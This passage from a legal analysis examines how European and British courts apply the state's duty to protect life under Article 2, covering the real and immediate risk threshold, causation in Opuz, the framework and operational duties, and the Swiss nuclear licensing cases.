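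The parents then went to Strasbourg, where the European Court found no violation in November 2012. Australia's Human Rights Law Centre reports in *Scope of the obligation to protect life* that the judges did not think the circumstances had created a duty to act. Vučinić (2012) wrote in *Concurring Opinion of Judge Vučinić* that he had voted with the others after "considerable hesitation". He accepted that the Law Lords had applied the Osman test properly "in a technical sense", but believed it should have been very clear from the start that Brougham was violent and dangerous.

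### Melanie Rabone's weekend at home

The threshold next came up in a hospital case. Carol Savage, a detained psychiatric patient, walked out of her hospital in 2004 and died under a train. The hospital trust argued that her daughter had to prove gross negligence. Mental Health Law Online's *Savage v South Essex Partnership NHS Foundation Trust* records that the Court of Appeal disagreed and applied the Osman test to the risk of self-harm. In December 2008 the House of Lords also held that a hospital owes the operational duty to a detained patient who is at real and immediate risk of suicide.

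Melanie Rabone, who was 24, was in hospital voluntarily rather than detained, according to the UK Supreme Court's official summary of its judgment in *Rabone and another v Pennine Care NHS Foundation Trust* (2012). She tried to kill herself on 4 March 2005, cut both wrists on 31 March and tied a flex around her neck on 11 April, after which she agreed to be admitted. A nurse assessed her as a moderate to high suicide risk, staff checked on her every 15 minutes, and a doctor noted that she should be assessed for compulsory detention if she tried to leave. Her father warned the staff more than once against letting her home too soon. On 19 April her consultant let her go home for two days and nights, although her mother was worried. She killed herself the next day.

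The hospital trust admitted negligence but denied breaching Article 2, and both lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court unanimously found for her parents. Lord Dyson, who wrote the leading judgment, had been one of the three judges in the soldiers' case ten years earlier.

Lawyers usually quote figures from the psychiatric evidence that put her chance of suicide at about 5% when she left the hospital, rising to about 20% within days. The official summary contains no percentage, and the court's reasoning does not depend on one. Dyson held that the risk was real because the expert psychiatrists agreed that any ordinarily competent and responsible psychiatrist would have thought she needed protection against suicide. *Rabone & Anor v Pennine Care NHS Foundation*, a summary by the British law reform organisation JUSTICE, gives his definition of a real risk as one that is "substantial or significant"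 rather than remote or fanciful. He rejected the trust's argument that the parents had to show that suicide was likely, or at least fairly likely.

The percentages are somewhat suspect because experts produced them for a trial, when everybody knew that she had died, and because a psychiatrist cannot count outcomes among identical patients. But the staff's own notes support them. She had harmed herself three times in less than six weeks, and the nurse's assessment, if anything, suggested a risk above 5%. Using professional opinion as the measure is also practical, because a hospital can ask its doctors whether a patient needs protection without waiting for a number. It is less helpful where no profession has an agreed view of what a dangerous case looks like.

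### "Present and continuing"

The definition of "immediate" that British courts now use appears to come from a 2004 case in Northern Ireland, in which the judge described a real risk as one that is objectively verified and an immediate risk as one that is present and continuing. Lord Carswell repeated this description in the anonymity case in 2007, in the same paragraph where he called the threshold high. The trial judge in Van Colle also used the phrase "present and continuing", but as part of the lower standard for witnesses that the House of Lords went on to reject. When Lord Hope dealt with the facts, he asked whether violence was "imminent". So after 2008 it was unclear whether the 2004 definition still applied.

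In Rabone, Lord Dyson, with the agreement of the whole court, adopted the view that a risk is immediate if it exists when the authority fails to act, but not if it will arise only later. A patient who is well today but may relapse next year is therefore not at immediate risk. Melanie's risk of suicide existed when she left the hospital and lasted through her two days of leave, so it was immediate, and nobody had to show that she was about to act at a particular hour. The Grand Chamber later came close to the same reading in Kurt.

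The definition does not specify how long a present risk may last. In Rabone, the leave lasted two days, and the estimated risk rose quickly within that time. A steady risk of 5% spread over ten years would also be present and continuing, at least in the dictionary sense, but the risk on any given weekend would be roughly one two-hundredth of what it would be if the same 5% were spread over a fortnight. The Supreme Court did not need to decide whether such a risk would be enough.

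### Whether 5% would do for a stranger

A 5% risk of death is not enough on its own to create an operational duty. If an operation carries that risk, for example, the state normally owes the patient only the framework duty. The Supreme Court therefore had to explain why Melanie Rabone's case was different before it looked at the size of the risk.

In Rabone, the court relied on the patient's relationship with the hospital. She was there because she might kill herself, her mental state made her extremely vulnerable, and the trust had assumed responsibility for her and had her under its control. She was a voluntary patient, but the doctors could and should have detained her if she had insisted on leaving, so the court thought the difference between her and a detained patient was only formal. The judges also asked whether a danger was exceptional or an ordinary hazard of the person's situation,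 like those a soldier accepts.

These factors explain the duty. An adult in good mental health is normally free to take risks with her own life, and the state would have to intrude a great deal to stop her. That objection is much weaker when illness has impaired her judgment and she has put herself in the care of doctors. The staff also knew far more about their patient than the police usually know about anyone, and to protect her they only had to refuse the leave. In Solicitors Journal's *Supreme Court goes beyond Strasbourg in right-to-life ruling*, Poole, a barrister in the case, suggested that any vulnerable person, in hospital or not, could now rely on the duty if a public authority had assumed responsibility for them. He expected only exceptional cases to succeed.

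Whether the state has an operational duty to protect someone outside its care depends on where the danger comes from. If a woman living at home has the same 5% risk of suicide as Melanie Rabone, and no public body has taken her into its care, Rabone does not establish a duty to protect her. If a criminal is threatening her, she does not need to show that the state assumed responsibility for her, because the European Court refused to require this in Osman. The Law Lords insisted that the test is constant, so a 5% chance that he will kill her ought to count as a real risk, as Melanie Rabone's did.

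She could not demand the same protection, though. Lord Brown cited a newspaper report that in one year the police had warned more than a thousand people of plots to murder them. The police can warn them all, but could not give each of them a bodyguard for months. Keeping one patient on a hospital ward is much less difficult. A stranger at the same percentage risk could therefore be owed the duty and still be entitled to little more than a warning and a quick response to her calls.

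### Later rulings

Dyson also wrote the leading judgment in *Sarjantson* (2013). Callers had told Humberside Police that a group of men was attacking people in the street, and the men seriously injured the claimant before officers arrived. A judge had thrown out his claim because the police could not have identified him as a victim. The Court of Appeal restored it, holding that the police owed the duty to people they knew to be in danger near the violence, whether or not officers could name them. The decision brought British law into line with the European cases on unnamed victims. It did not lower the probability required, because a gang already using weapons is among the clearest risks the police face.

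Later British cases show that a body can be responsible for protecting someone from one danger but not another. In *Morahan* (2022), a voluntary psychiatric patient died of an accidental drug overdose at home, and the Court of Appeal found that the hospital had not owed an operational duty to protect her from that risk. In *Maguire* (2023), a woman with Down's syndrome who lived in a care home died after a medical emergency, and the Supreme Court held that the state's responsibility for her care did not make it answerable under Article 2 for every risk to her health.

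Of these cases, *Gardner*, a 2022 High Court ruling, comes closest to a danger facing a large part of the population. Relatives of people who had died of Covid-19 in care homes complained that the government had moved hospital patients into the homes without enough precautions. The chance of death was far from fanciful for many residents, but the judges found no European authority for an operational duty to protect such a broad group from a pandemic. The relatives won only on the separate ground that parts of the policy were irrational.

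### A high threshold and a 5% chance

These rulings are more consistent than their wording suggests. When Lord Brown called the Osman test stringent, he pointed out that the Osman family had lost on strong facts. They lost because the police had not been in a position to see a risk to their lives, and the court never decided how large a risk would have been enough. The test is stringent in the sense that it is hard to prove what officials should have recognised.

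Van Colle is consistent with Rabone on probability too. Bingham called the threat "remote", the word Dyson later contrasted with "real". Brown noted official statistics that 10% of crimes lead to intimidation. Murders of witnesses are far rarer than that, so a threatening phone call from a petty thief would suggest a chance of death well below 5%. This argument depends on what Ridley is taken to have known. If he should have connected the call with the bribes and the three fires, the probability would have been higher, and "remote" would probably no longer have been a fair description.

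If "a very high degree of risk" refers to probability, the phrase cannot be reconciled with Rabone, because one chance in twenty is not very high in ordinary English. The phrase also conflicts with an example in the soldiers' case, where it appears. The judges thought that a credible bomb threat to a courthouse would normally oblige the authorities to clear the building while they investigated, although most such threats presumably come to nothing. Rabone is the later and higher authority, and the judge who wrote it had also put his name to the earlier phrase.

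It is still unsettled how far below 5% a risk can fall before it becomes remote. Rabone gives little guidance, because the court was sure that the risk to Melanie Rabone was above the threshold and did not need to decide where the threshold was. The bomb example suggests that judges may treat a smaller chance of death as enough where the precaution is quick and cheap, but that is hard to reconcile with the Law Lords' insistence on one constant standard.

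## Opuz v Turkey: whether state action could have changed the outcome

A government that failed to act can argue that the victim would have died anyway. This argument helped the British government in Osman, where the Court doubted that the missing measures would have stopped Paget-Lewis. The majority in Kurt reasoned similarly about the risk assessment that the police never made for the children. How well the argument works depends on how much proof of causation the Court requires.

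### Why "but for" suits omissions badly

Lawyers usually test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. If a driver runs over a pedestrian, the court imagines the same events without the car, and the pedestrian is unharmed. With an omission, the court has to imagine something that never happened, such as an arrest, and guess how people would have reacted. The suspect might have got bail, lost interest or waited.

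The authorities' failure may also explain why evidence is missing. If the police never searched a house, nobody can say whether they would have found the gun. The European Court of Human Rights starts from a standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, although it applies that standard flexibly when evidence is hard to obtain. An applicant who had to prove beyond reasonable doubt what would have happened if the police had made an arrest would almost always lose.

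### The children in Dumfries

In *E. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2002), a child abuse case, the European Court of Human Rights rejected the "but for" test. Four siblings from Scotland complained under Article 3, which forbids ill-treatment, that social workers had not protected them from their mother's partner, W.H. In January 1977 he pleaded guilty to indecent behaviour towards two of the sisters, and a judge put him on probation for two years. The government accepted that he no longer had permission to live with the family.

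One social worker suspected that the couple were still together but never saw W.H. in 22 visits over about five months. His successor visited unexpectedly two or three times and found W.H. "just leaving". The abuse continued, and one of the sisters later recalled that W.H. used to hide when social workers came and that she had been too frightened of him to speak.

The government admitted serious failings. The social workers had not referred the children to the official who could have brought them before a welfare hearing, and they had left the abuse out of reports on two of the sisters. But the government argued that better work would not necessarily have uncovered anything, since the children had been in contact with social services for years without telling anyone.

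The Court replied that applicants did not have to show that the ill-treatment would not have happened but for the authorities' failure. It was enough that the authorities had failed to take a reasonable step that offered "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". The judges cited no earlier case for this formula, but in the next paragraph they echoed the Osman test, concluding that proper management might reasonably have been expected to avoid the damage or at least reduce it.

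Under this formula, applicants need to show only a chance of a better outcome, and that outcome can be something less than complete prevention, such as an earlier end to the abuse. It is harder to say how small the chance can be, because the facts in this case strongly favoured the applicants. The government had conceded that a referral would probably have led to a supervision order for one sister, and the Court found that the failings had a "significant influence" on events.

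### The last two weeks in Diyarbakır

In *Opuz v. Turkey* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights applied the same standard to a killing. Nahide Opuz complained that the Turkish authorities had not protected her mother from Opuz's husband, H.O. Between 1995 and 1998 he beat both women, pulled a knife on his wife and drove a car into the two of them. A court sentenced him to three months in prison for the mother's injuries, then commuted the sentence to a fine. In October 2001 he stabbed his wife seven times. The police took his statement and released him, and a court later fined him again and let him pay in eight instalments. Opuz moved in with her mother.

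On 27 February 2002 the mother wrote to the prosecutor that her life was in immediate danger, and asked the police to tap her telephone and act against H.O. The prosecutor asked the telephone company for a list of her callers. On 11 March she was moving to Izmir, travelling in a pick-up truck with her furniture, when H.O. got out of a taxi in front of the truck and shot and killed her. The prosecutor repeated his request to the telephone company on 3 April, more than three weeks later.

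The Court found that the authorities could have foreseen a lethal attack. It acknowledged that it could not be certain that the applicant's mother would have lived if they had acted differently, and then relied on the formula from E. and Others. It did not discuss whether a standard developed for ill-treatment should also apply to the right to life, although it is equally hard in both kinds of case for the state to prove or disprove what would have happened.

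The authorities could have detained H.O. or done something about the shotgun he was allegedly using to threaten the family. Under a 1998 law, a judge could order a violent spouse to stay away from the family's home and hand over his weapons for up to six months, and could have him arrested if he disobeyed. The government argued that there was no tangible evidence of imminent danger, and that interfering further after the women withdrew their complaints would have violated their right to private and family life. The Court replied that the authorities had never considered whether detaining him would be disproportionate.

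None of the lesser measures was certain to save the mother. H.O. had allegedly said he would find and kill her wherever she went, and he shot her on the road, not at a home that a judge could have ordered him to avoid. He also possessed the gun illegally, so he might not have handed it over. Under a "but for" test, Turkey could have cast doubt on each measure. The Court did not estimate their effects or say that the authorities were obliged to detain him. It found a violation of Article 2 because they had done almost nothing for two weeks except take statements.

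The Court also criticised the law on assault. Prosecutors could not pursue the less serious cases once the victim withdrew her complaint, and the women had repeatedly withdrawn theirs. The mother's lawyer had told the prosecutor that they did so because H.O. threatened to kill them. The Court held that this rule, together with the repeated failure to prosecute, had deprived the mother of protection. The causal link to her death is loose, because a conviction for the lesser assault charge in 1996 would not have kept H.O. in prison until 2002. The maximum sentence was six months, which a court could increase by half for an attack on a relative. But a conviction might have deterred him, or made officials take the mother's letters more seriously.

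### Danger, inaction and reasonable measures

When a court decides whether a state failed to protect someone, it has to consider how both the danger and the state's inaction are causally linked to the harm. In Opuz, nobody disputed that H.O. had killed the mother, so the only difficult link was between her death and the authorities' inaction. In a pollution case, it may be just as hard to prove that the pollution caused the illness. The real-prospect standard does not help with that, because it concerns only the effect of the measures the state failed to take.

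The standard also covers only reasonable measures. Detaining every man whom a woman reported for violence would have a real prospect of preventing some killings, but it would also mean detaining many people unlawfully. If a measure was easy and reasonable but had no chance of helping, omitting it does not make the state responsible for the death. Between these extremes, the chance of success affects what is reasonable. Officials can fairly refuse to spend months on something that will probably fail, but they would struggle to defend not making a phone call that might work. The ruling against Norway over the divers' decompression tables fits this reasoning.

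### A measure that cuts a 10% risk to 8%

Suppose 1,000 women each face a 10% risk that a violent partner will kill them, and some police measure would reduce the risk to 8%. About 100 of them would die without the measure and about 80 with it. Assuming the measure never causes a death that would not otherwise have happened, it would have prevented about 20 of the 100 deaths. Nobody can tell which 20, so for any woman who died without it, the chance that it would have saved her is about one in five.

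If "but for" causation means that the measure would more likely than not have prevented the death, all 100 families lose, including the 20 whose relatives would have lived. They could win only if the measure would have cut the risk to below 5%. The police could therefore omit this measure every time without ever being held responsible for a death, even though the omission would cause one in five of the deaths.

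Under the real-prospect standard, the families should normally satisfy the causal requirement. The Court has not set a percentage, but a one-in-five chance of survival is hardly remote or fanciful, the words that British judges contrast with a "real" risk. A government might object that the measure lowers the risk by only two percentage points, but that figure is more relevant to whether the measure is reasonable. Before the killings, the police would have to apply it to 50 women to save one life. Fifty home visits would be a modest burden. Severely restricting 50 men for months, when about 45 of them would never have killed anyone, would be much harder to justify.

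The causal standard in Opuz does not exclude small risks, because a measure that cuts a risk from 0.1% to 0.08% still prevents a fifth of the expected deaths. Applicants must prove separately that the risk was real and immediate.

### One country's share of a worldwide harm

In all these examples, one state alone could have removed a noticeable part of the danger, which no single government can do with climate change. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 women, with an average age of 73, complained that Swiss climate policy left them exposed to heatwaves. The Grand Chamber found a violation of Article 8, the right to private and family life, and did not decide whether Switzerland also violated Article 2.

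In KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland, the judges divided causation into four questions: whether emissions change the climate, whether climate change affects human rights, how a state's conduct relates to harm or risk to particular people, and how to attribute responsibility to one state among many. For the scientific question, they relied on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which Switzerland did not challenge. They accepted that the link between one country's omissions and the harm suffered there was "more tenuous and indirect" than in cases of local pollution. But they did not apply a strict "but for" test, because they reasoned that states have a duty to reduce climate risks and that neglecting it makes those risks worse.

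The Swiss government also argued that Switzerland's share of global emissions was small. The Court replied that each state has its own share of responsibility, which depends on its capabilities, and cannot excuse itself by pointing to other states. It relied on the United Nations climate convention, whose parties accept "common but differentiated responsibilities", and on the general rule in international law that when several states are responsible, each answers for its own conduct.

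The Court then considered the "drop in the ocean" argument, that one country's cuts would make no difference to the global climate. It answered with the real-prospect standard, adding that states should read that standard in light of their commitment under the climate convention to prevent or minimise the causes of climate change and mitigate its effects.

The Opuz standard is less convincing for emission cuts than it looks, because it was a response to a different problem. In Opuz, detaining H.O. might have saved the mother's life or changed nothing, and nobody could know which. The effect of one small country's emission cuts is more predictable, but tiny. If the cuts reduced a 10% risk of death to 9.99%, they would prevent one in every thousand deaths that would otherwise occur. That is hard to call a real prospect of changing the outcome for any particular person, unless even the slightest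 mitigation counts.

The argument about shared responsibility is stronger. If each state could avoid responsibility because its own contribution was small, none would be responsible for the harm they cause together. But this reasoning depends heavily on Switzerland's existing treaty commitments, so it would be less secure for a global danger where states had not agreed to divide the work.

### Remoteness and the critics

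Judge Eicke, who had dissented in Kotilainen, dissented again. He approached causation by asking whether the applicants were close enough to the harm to complain at all. Earlier decisions about a steelworks in Luxembourg and French nuclear tests in Tahiti had required applicants to show a sufficient probability of damage, and consequences that were "not too remote". Eicke thought no individual was ever likely to prove this about a state's failure to cut emissions. He considered any causal connection there might be with a risk to life "plainly too remote" to engage Article 2.

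He also doubted that the Court could judge whether a country's climate measures were adequate. Switzerland's latest report under the climate convention ran to 297 pages, and a team of 21 experts had reviewed an earlier submission. This is a serious objection, because judges who cannot assess a measure will struggle to say how likely it was to succeed. His argument about remoteness is more persuasive against individual claims, which the majority rejected. It leaves open who should be held responsible for a harm with many small contributors. He did accept that the Court might, in exceptional circumstances, relax its rules on who can complain.

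*The Limits of Climate Change Litigation in the European Court of Human Rights*, an anonymised academic manuscript, calls the Court's understanding of the real-prospect principle "highly novel", because Swiss compliance alone could not materially change the applicants' circumstances. It finds the judgment largely consistent with earlier environmental cases, except on causation and the association's right to sue.

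Stoyanova makes a more basic criticism in Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and the Question(s) of Causation* (2024). She argues that the real-prospect test concerns whether a particular missing measure could have made a difference, so it has nothing to do with dividing responsibility between states. She also objects that the Court did not say whether the test changes when the complaint is about a risk instead of harm that has already happened, and that the test's role in the finding of a breach is unclear.

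In KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland, the Court ruled against Switzerland because its regulatory framework had gaps, including a failure to quantify national limits on emissions, and because it had not acted in time. The Court did not establish how much those gaps had worsened any heatwave. In its hospital cases, by contrast, an applicant must show that a gap in the rules worked to the patient's detriment. The judgment is therefore weak authority for the claim that the police breach Article 2 whenever they omit a measure with a tiny chance of preventing a killing. In Opuz, the measures the police had neglected included detaining the killer, which could have kept him away from his victim altogether.

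## Fernandes de Oliveira and Smiljanić: regulating and intervening

In KlimaSeniorinnen the Court found fault with Switzerland's rules, and in Opuz mainly with officials who had left a violent man free. A single death can raise both kinds of complaint. A family may say that a hospital had poor procedures and that its staff overlooked a patient who was plainly in danger. The Court assesses the first complaint under the framework duty and the second under the operational duty.

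### A voluntary patient in Coimbra

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Fernandes de Oliveira v. Portugal* (2019) describes a Portuguese man, A.J., who had several mental illnesses and an addiction to alcohol and prescription drugs. Between 1984 and 2000 he entered the Sobral Cid psychiatric hospital in Coimbra eight times, always voluntarily. His last stay began on 2 April 2000, the day after he took an overdose. Staff confined him to his pavilion in pyjamas for the first week, then let him walk in the unfenced grounds and spend two weekends at home.

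On 25 April, during the Easter break, he drank so much that his mother took him to an emergency department, which sent him back to Sobral Cid. The hospital had no clinical record for him from 4 p.m. on 26 April until 8 a.m. on 27 April, and no record of a doctor seeing him after his return. On 27 April he seemed calm and ate his afternoon snack at about 4.45 p.m. At 5.37 p.m. he jumped in front of a train, still in his pyjamas. Staff noticed that he was missing at dinner, around 7 p.m.

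His mother sued the hospital and lost after more than eleven years, a delay that violated Article 2. In 2017 a Chamber of the European Court unanimously held that the state had violated Article 2 by failing to prevent the death, but the Grand Chamber rejected that finding by 15 votes to 2.

### Two tests for one death

The Grand Chamber first considered the framework duty. It asked whether any defect in Portugal's rules had worked to A.J.'s detriment, rather than reviewing the rules in the abstract.

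The judges found no such defect. Portuguese law favoured care in the least restrictive setting possible, which justified the open grounds. Staff checked that patients were present at meals and when giving out medication, and they could confine a patient to his pavilion or an isolation room. Portugal had no written guidelines on restraint until 2011, but the judges thought the hospital had the means it needed without them. They also saw no causal link between the emergency procedure and the death, because A.J. had died before anybody knew he was missing.

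The Grand Chamber then settled an open question by holding that hospitals owe the operational duty to voluntary psychiatric patients as well as to detained ones. It reasoned that mental illness may impair a voluntary patient's decision to end his life, and that his treatment also involves some restraint. The judges added that they might scrutinise a hospital more strictly where a court had ordered the patient's admission.

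To decide whether staff should have recognised a real and immediate risk of suicide, the Court considered five factors from its earlier cases, mostly about people in custody: a history of mental health problems, a grave condition, previous attempts, suicidal thoughts or threats, and signs of distress. A.J. had a long history of serious illness and had attempted suicide less than four weeks before. But he had shown no suicidal thoughts since his admission, and the Court accepted the Portuguese courts' view that his drinking at Easter was reckless rather than suicidal. A psychiatrist appointed for the Portuguese proceedings had written that the probability of suicide was not negligible, but A.J.'s symptoms did not suggest it was imminent. The Grand Chamber held that nobody had established an immediate risk in the days before his death, so it did not consider what the staff should have done.

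The lack of an immediate risk defeated only the operational complaint. If the hospital had lacked a system for checking on its patients, A.J.'s mother might have won under the framework duty without proving that anyone should have expected a suicide that week.

Judge Pinto de Albuquerque, joined by Judge Harutyunyan, thought the regulatory framework described by the majority did not exist. In his view the hospital operated in a "legal black hole" in 2000, with no rules on which restrictions staff could impose, on whom or for how long. He relied on the Council of Europe's anti-torture committee, which found in 2012 that staff there still decided ad hoc when to keep certain patients in pyjamas. The objection is serious, because if judges accept staff habits as a regulatory framework, it becomes hard for a family to prove that a state has none. His argument is weaker on whether the lack of rules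 contributed to the death, because a written policy on restraint would not obviously have made staff confine a patient who appeared well.

He also pointed to the French prisoner Renolde, who killed himself 18 days after an earlier attempt. The Court found a violation in that case although the immediacy of the risk varied. A.J. killed himself 26 days after his earlier attempt and two days after a severe drinking episode. The majority did not respond directly to this comparison, though Renolde was in prison, and the Court has long expected more of authorities that lock people up.

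### When a defect in the system counts

The Grand Chamber took its framework test from the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v. Portugal* (2017). A widow complained that her husband had died after a hospital infection, a late diagnosis and other medical mistakes. The Court held that in cases of medical negligence the state's duty to prevent deaths is limited to regulation. If the system is sound, neither one doctor's mistake nor poor coordination between two departments breaches that duty.

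However, because regulation includes supervision and enforcement, the Court accepted two exceptional situations in which the state is responsible for what health-care staff do. In the first, staff knowingly deny a patient life-saving emergency treatment. Turkish doctors, for example, refused a pregnant woman an urgent operation because she could not pay, and she died in an ambulance. In the second, a structural failure in hospital services deprives patients of such treatment, and the authorities knew or ought to have known of the danger but did not act.

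The Court attached four conditions. Staff must have gone beyond negligence by withholding emergency treatment when they were fully aware that the patient's life was at risk. The failure in the service must be genuinely structural, not just a few separate mistakes. It must be linked to the patient's harm, and it must result from the state's failure to regulate, supervise or enforce. The Court required all four, which is odd because it had just presented deliberate refusal and structural failure as separate situations. Read literally, the judgment would require a family to prove both.

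The widow's case met none of these conditions. She complained of bad treatment, but the exceptions concern patients who receive no treatment, and she did not argue that Portugal's rules were inadequate. A panel of infectious-disease specialists had criticised the hospital in general terms, but it cited no evidence and did not say that the problem it described had contributed decisively to the death. The Court therefore found no violation of the duty to protect her husband's life.

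### A driver with 35 police records

At about 2 a.m. on 7 July 2012, a well-known businessman drove an SUV through a red light in Zagreb and killed a motorcyclist who was crossing on green. The driver, whom the European Court of Human Rights calls D.M., had at least 1.89 grams of alcohol per kilogram of blood. The Court's judgment in *Smiljanić v. Croatia* (2021) sets out what the authorities already knew about him.

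Since March 2000 the police had recorded the driver 35 times for traffic offences, including drink-driving, speeding and ignoring road signs (the Court elsewhere counts 32). Seventeen of these led to fines of about €13 to €130. The authorities had taken his licence away twice, for three months in 2001–2002 and for three days in 2006. Ten cases against him failed, nine because the time limit had passed and one because the police had mishandled it.

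In October 2010 the police caught him drink-driving again and ordered his licence confiscated for nine months. He challenged the order. In June 2011 a court fined him about €260 and let him keep the licence, on the mistaken ground that he had no previous convictions. An appeal court quashed that judgment, and the case was still pending when he killed the motorcyclist.

The motorcyclist's parents and sister complained that Croatia had not dealt with the danger D.M. posed to the public. The government replied that it had prosecuted him repeatedly and that it was unclear what else it could have done.

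The Court found little wrong with Croatian law. Judges could seize or confiscate a licence if a driver was likely to reoffend, and could order treatment for alcohol abuse. The authorities could also cancel repeat offenders' licences. But they had hardly used these powers against D.M., and the small fines did not deter him. The Court criticised the lack of a "comprehensive and integrated approach" and held by six votes to one that Croatia had violated Article 2. It found a separate violation in the aftermath, when the courts sentenced D.M. to less than the three-year minimum and the authorities took a year to put him in prison.

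### Breach without a real and immediate risk

The Court expressly distinguished the Croatian case from those about protecting an identified person from a real and immediate risk, and did not apply the Osman test. Croatia would probably have won under that test, because nobody could have identified the motorcyclist in advance and most drunken journeys do not end in a death. D.M.'s latest conviction was for an offence committed in November 2010, and nothing suggested that he would be more dangerous that July than in any other month.

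The Court's reasoning under the framework duty did not depend on any of these things. Driving can kill, so the state must have rules that deter dangerous driving. Because the duty includes enforcement, the Court looked at what had happened when D.M. broke those rules. The police, the prosecuting authorities and the courts had treated him leniently for twelve years. The Court concluded that these failures at different levels went beyond one official's mistake and had worked to the motorcyclist's detriment. It did not require proof that he would have lived but for the failures, and refused to speculate about it. The connection was nonetheless close, because the driver who killed him was the one the authorities had failed to restrain, and was committing the same kind of offences as before.

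A known pattern therefore matters for a different reason under each duty. Under the operational duty, officials must be able to infer from it that a particular danger to life is real and immediate. In Smiljanić, the pattern showed that enforcement was not working, which the authorities could see from their own records without predicting anything.

The Court could have relied on the special duty of diligence it had announced for firearms in Kotilainen six months earlier. It cited that judgment only for its general principles, perhaps because it accepted that many people now see driving as not ordinarily very dangerous.

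Judge Wojtyczek, who dissented, called the result a "major shift of paradigm". The Grand Chamber had earlier separated general preventive measures for road safety from measures against an individual, and had tied the latter to the Osman test. Yet the majority listed measures Croatia should have taken against D.M., such as cancelling his licence or sending him for treatment. Neither D.M. nor the motorcyclist was in the authorities' charge, and the Court had not invited D.M. to respond. Wojtyczek also thought that keeping one driver off the road would hardly improve safety. For him, the real question was how Croatia treated traffic offenders in general, and the Court had no evidence on that.

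His last point is right, because one driver's file cannot show how a whole country enforces its traffic laws. But the failures in this file involved several authorities over many years, so they are hard to explain as one person's mistake. His fear of preventive restrictions on people who merely seem dangerous is less persuasive here, because D.M. had broken the law repeatedly and Croatian law already provided for most of the measures on the Court's list.

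### The duties compared

| | Framework duty | Operational duty |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | An activity in which life may be at stake | A real and immediate risk to life |
| Whom it protects | Everyone the activity could harm | An identified person, or in some cases members of the public exposed to a known danger |
| Knowledge needed | None about a particular victim; for a structural failure, authorities must have known of the problem or ought to have known | Officials knew of the particular danger or ought to have known |
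| Room for the state | Wide choice of rules and methods, but they must work in practice | Choice among reasonable measures within its legal powers |
| How applicants show a breach | The rules were inadequate or did not function, and this worked to the victim's detriment | Officials failed to take a reasonable measure that might have avoided the risk |

The row on knowledge is the least settled. In hospital cases the Court requires knowledge of structural failures, but it did not state that condition in Smiljanić, where the authorities' own records would have made it easy to satisfy.

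### Whether the line holds

The Grand Chamber has acknowledged that the duties can overlap. In one Turkish case, a premature baby died because hospitals in her region could not provide emergency care. The Court found that officials must have known of a real risk to many patients and had not taken reasonable steps to avert it, and that the government had not explained why those steps would have been an impossible or disproportionate burden. Nearly all of these findings are elements of the Osman test, but the Court treated the case as a failure of regulation. In Lopes de Sousa Fernandes, the Grand Chamber called this approach "akin to" the Osman test.

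The operational duty has also moved closer to the framework duty. Stoyanova traces in her book how the Court has modified the Osman test, changing who may cause the harm, whom it may threaten and how immediate the risk must be. Once the victims can be the public at large and the date of the harm need not be known, a duty to intervene starts to resemble a duty to run a good system. A lawyer can then describe the same omission as a failure under either duty. Croatia's failure to cancel D.M.'s licence was both poor enforcement and inaction against a dangerous man. Since only the operational duty requires a real and immediate risk, how the omission is classified could decide the case.

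Even so, there are good reasons to keep the distinction. General rules apply to everyone and give people notice of what they may not do, so a state can fairly use them against dangers that are remote for any one person. Intervening against an individual because of a prediction requires stronger evidence, since the prediction may be wrong and he may have done nothing unlawful. The distinction also protects officials. The British and Irish governments, as third parties in Lopes de Sousa Fernandes, feared that ordinary hospital mistakes would become human rights violations even in countries with sound regulation.

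A workable way to tell the duties apart is to ask whether officials had to judge what someone was about to do in order to do their job properly. If so, the complaint belongs under the operational duty. If they only had to apply existing rules to what had already happened, as with D.M.'s offences, it belongs under the framework duty. Some measures involve both, since a Croatian judge could seize a licence only after assessing the risk that the driver would reoffend.

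No officer stopped D.M. on the night of the collision, so his victim's family had to rely on events in the twelve years before it. If the police had stopped him half an hour earlier, seen that he was drunk and handed back his keys, the family could have argued that officers knew of a real and immediate risk to other road users, and that this one bad decision was enough for a breach.

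## Balmer-Schafroth and Athanassoglou: the remote nuclear accident

Most of the cases so far began with a death, but the applicants in two Swiss cases had suffered no injury. They lived beside nuclear power stations and feared an accident that was unlikely but could kill a great many people. These cases are the closest the Court has come to considering a technology of that kind. It decided both under Article 6 of the Convention, which gives people access to a court in disputes over their civil rights, rather than Article 2. It did not rule on whether Switzerland had done enough to protect its residents' lives.

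### The neighbours of Mühleberg

The ten applicants in *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (European Court of Human Rights, 1997) lived four to five kilometres from the Mühleberg power station, in its innermost emergency zone. In November 1990 the operating company asked the Federal Council (the Swiss government) to extend its licence indefinitely and let it produce 10% more power. More than 28,000 people objected, about 21,000 of them from Germany and Austria.

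The applicants attached several expert opinions to their objection. They argued that the plant had serious construction defects that could not be fixed, fell short of current safety standards and was more likely than usual to have an accident. They wanted the government to close it at once.

In December 1992 the Federal Council dismissed all the objections, extended the licence for ten years and allowed the extra output. It relied on official safety experts and an independent report on the nearby river. It accepted that power stations built twenty years earlier no longer met current technical standards, but thought that maintenance and modernisation could keep them safe.

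Nobody could appeal against this decision. The applicants complained to Strasbourg that no court had examined their objections. They also invoked Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, because no national authority could hear a complaint that Articles 2 and 8 had been breached. The European Commission of Human Rights found a violation of Article 6 by 16 votes to 12.

### "Serious, specific and, above all, imminent"

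Article 6 applies only if there is a genuine and serious dispute over a right that national law recognises, and the outcome of the proceedings is "directly decisive" for that right. A tenuous connection or a remote consequence is not enough.

The neighbours satisfied most of these conditions. The Grand Chamber accepted that Swiss law protected their physical integrity. It rejected the government's argument that the issue was too technical and political for judges, because the Federal Council had used the technical data only to check whether the plant met the legal conditions for a licence. It also held unanimously that the neighbours were victims, because the Federal Council had agreed to consider their objections.

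The applicants lost, by 12 votes to 8, on the link between the licence and their safety. The Court held that they had not shown that they personally faced a danger from the plant that was "not only serious but also specific and, above all, imminent". The effects of any measures the Federal Council might have ordered were therefore hypothetical, and the connection with the applicants' rights was "too tenuous and remote". The Court rejected the Article 13 complaint in one sentence, for the same reason.

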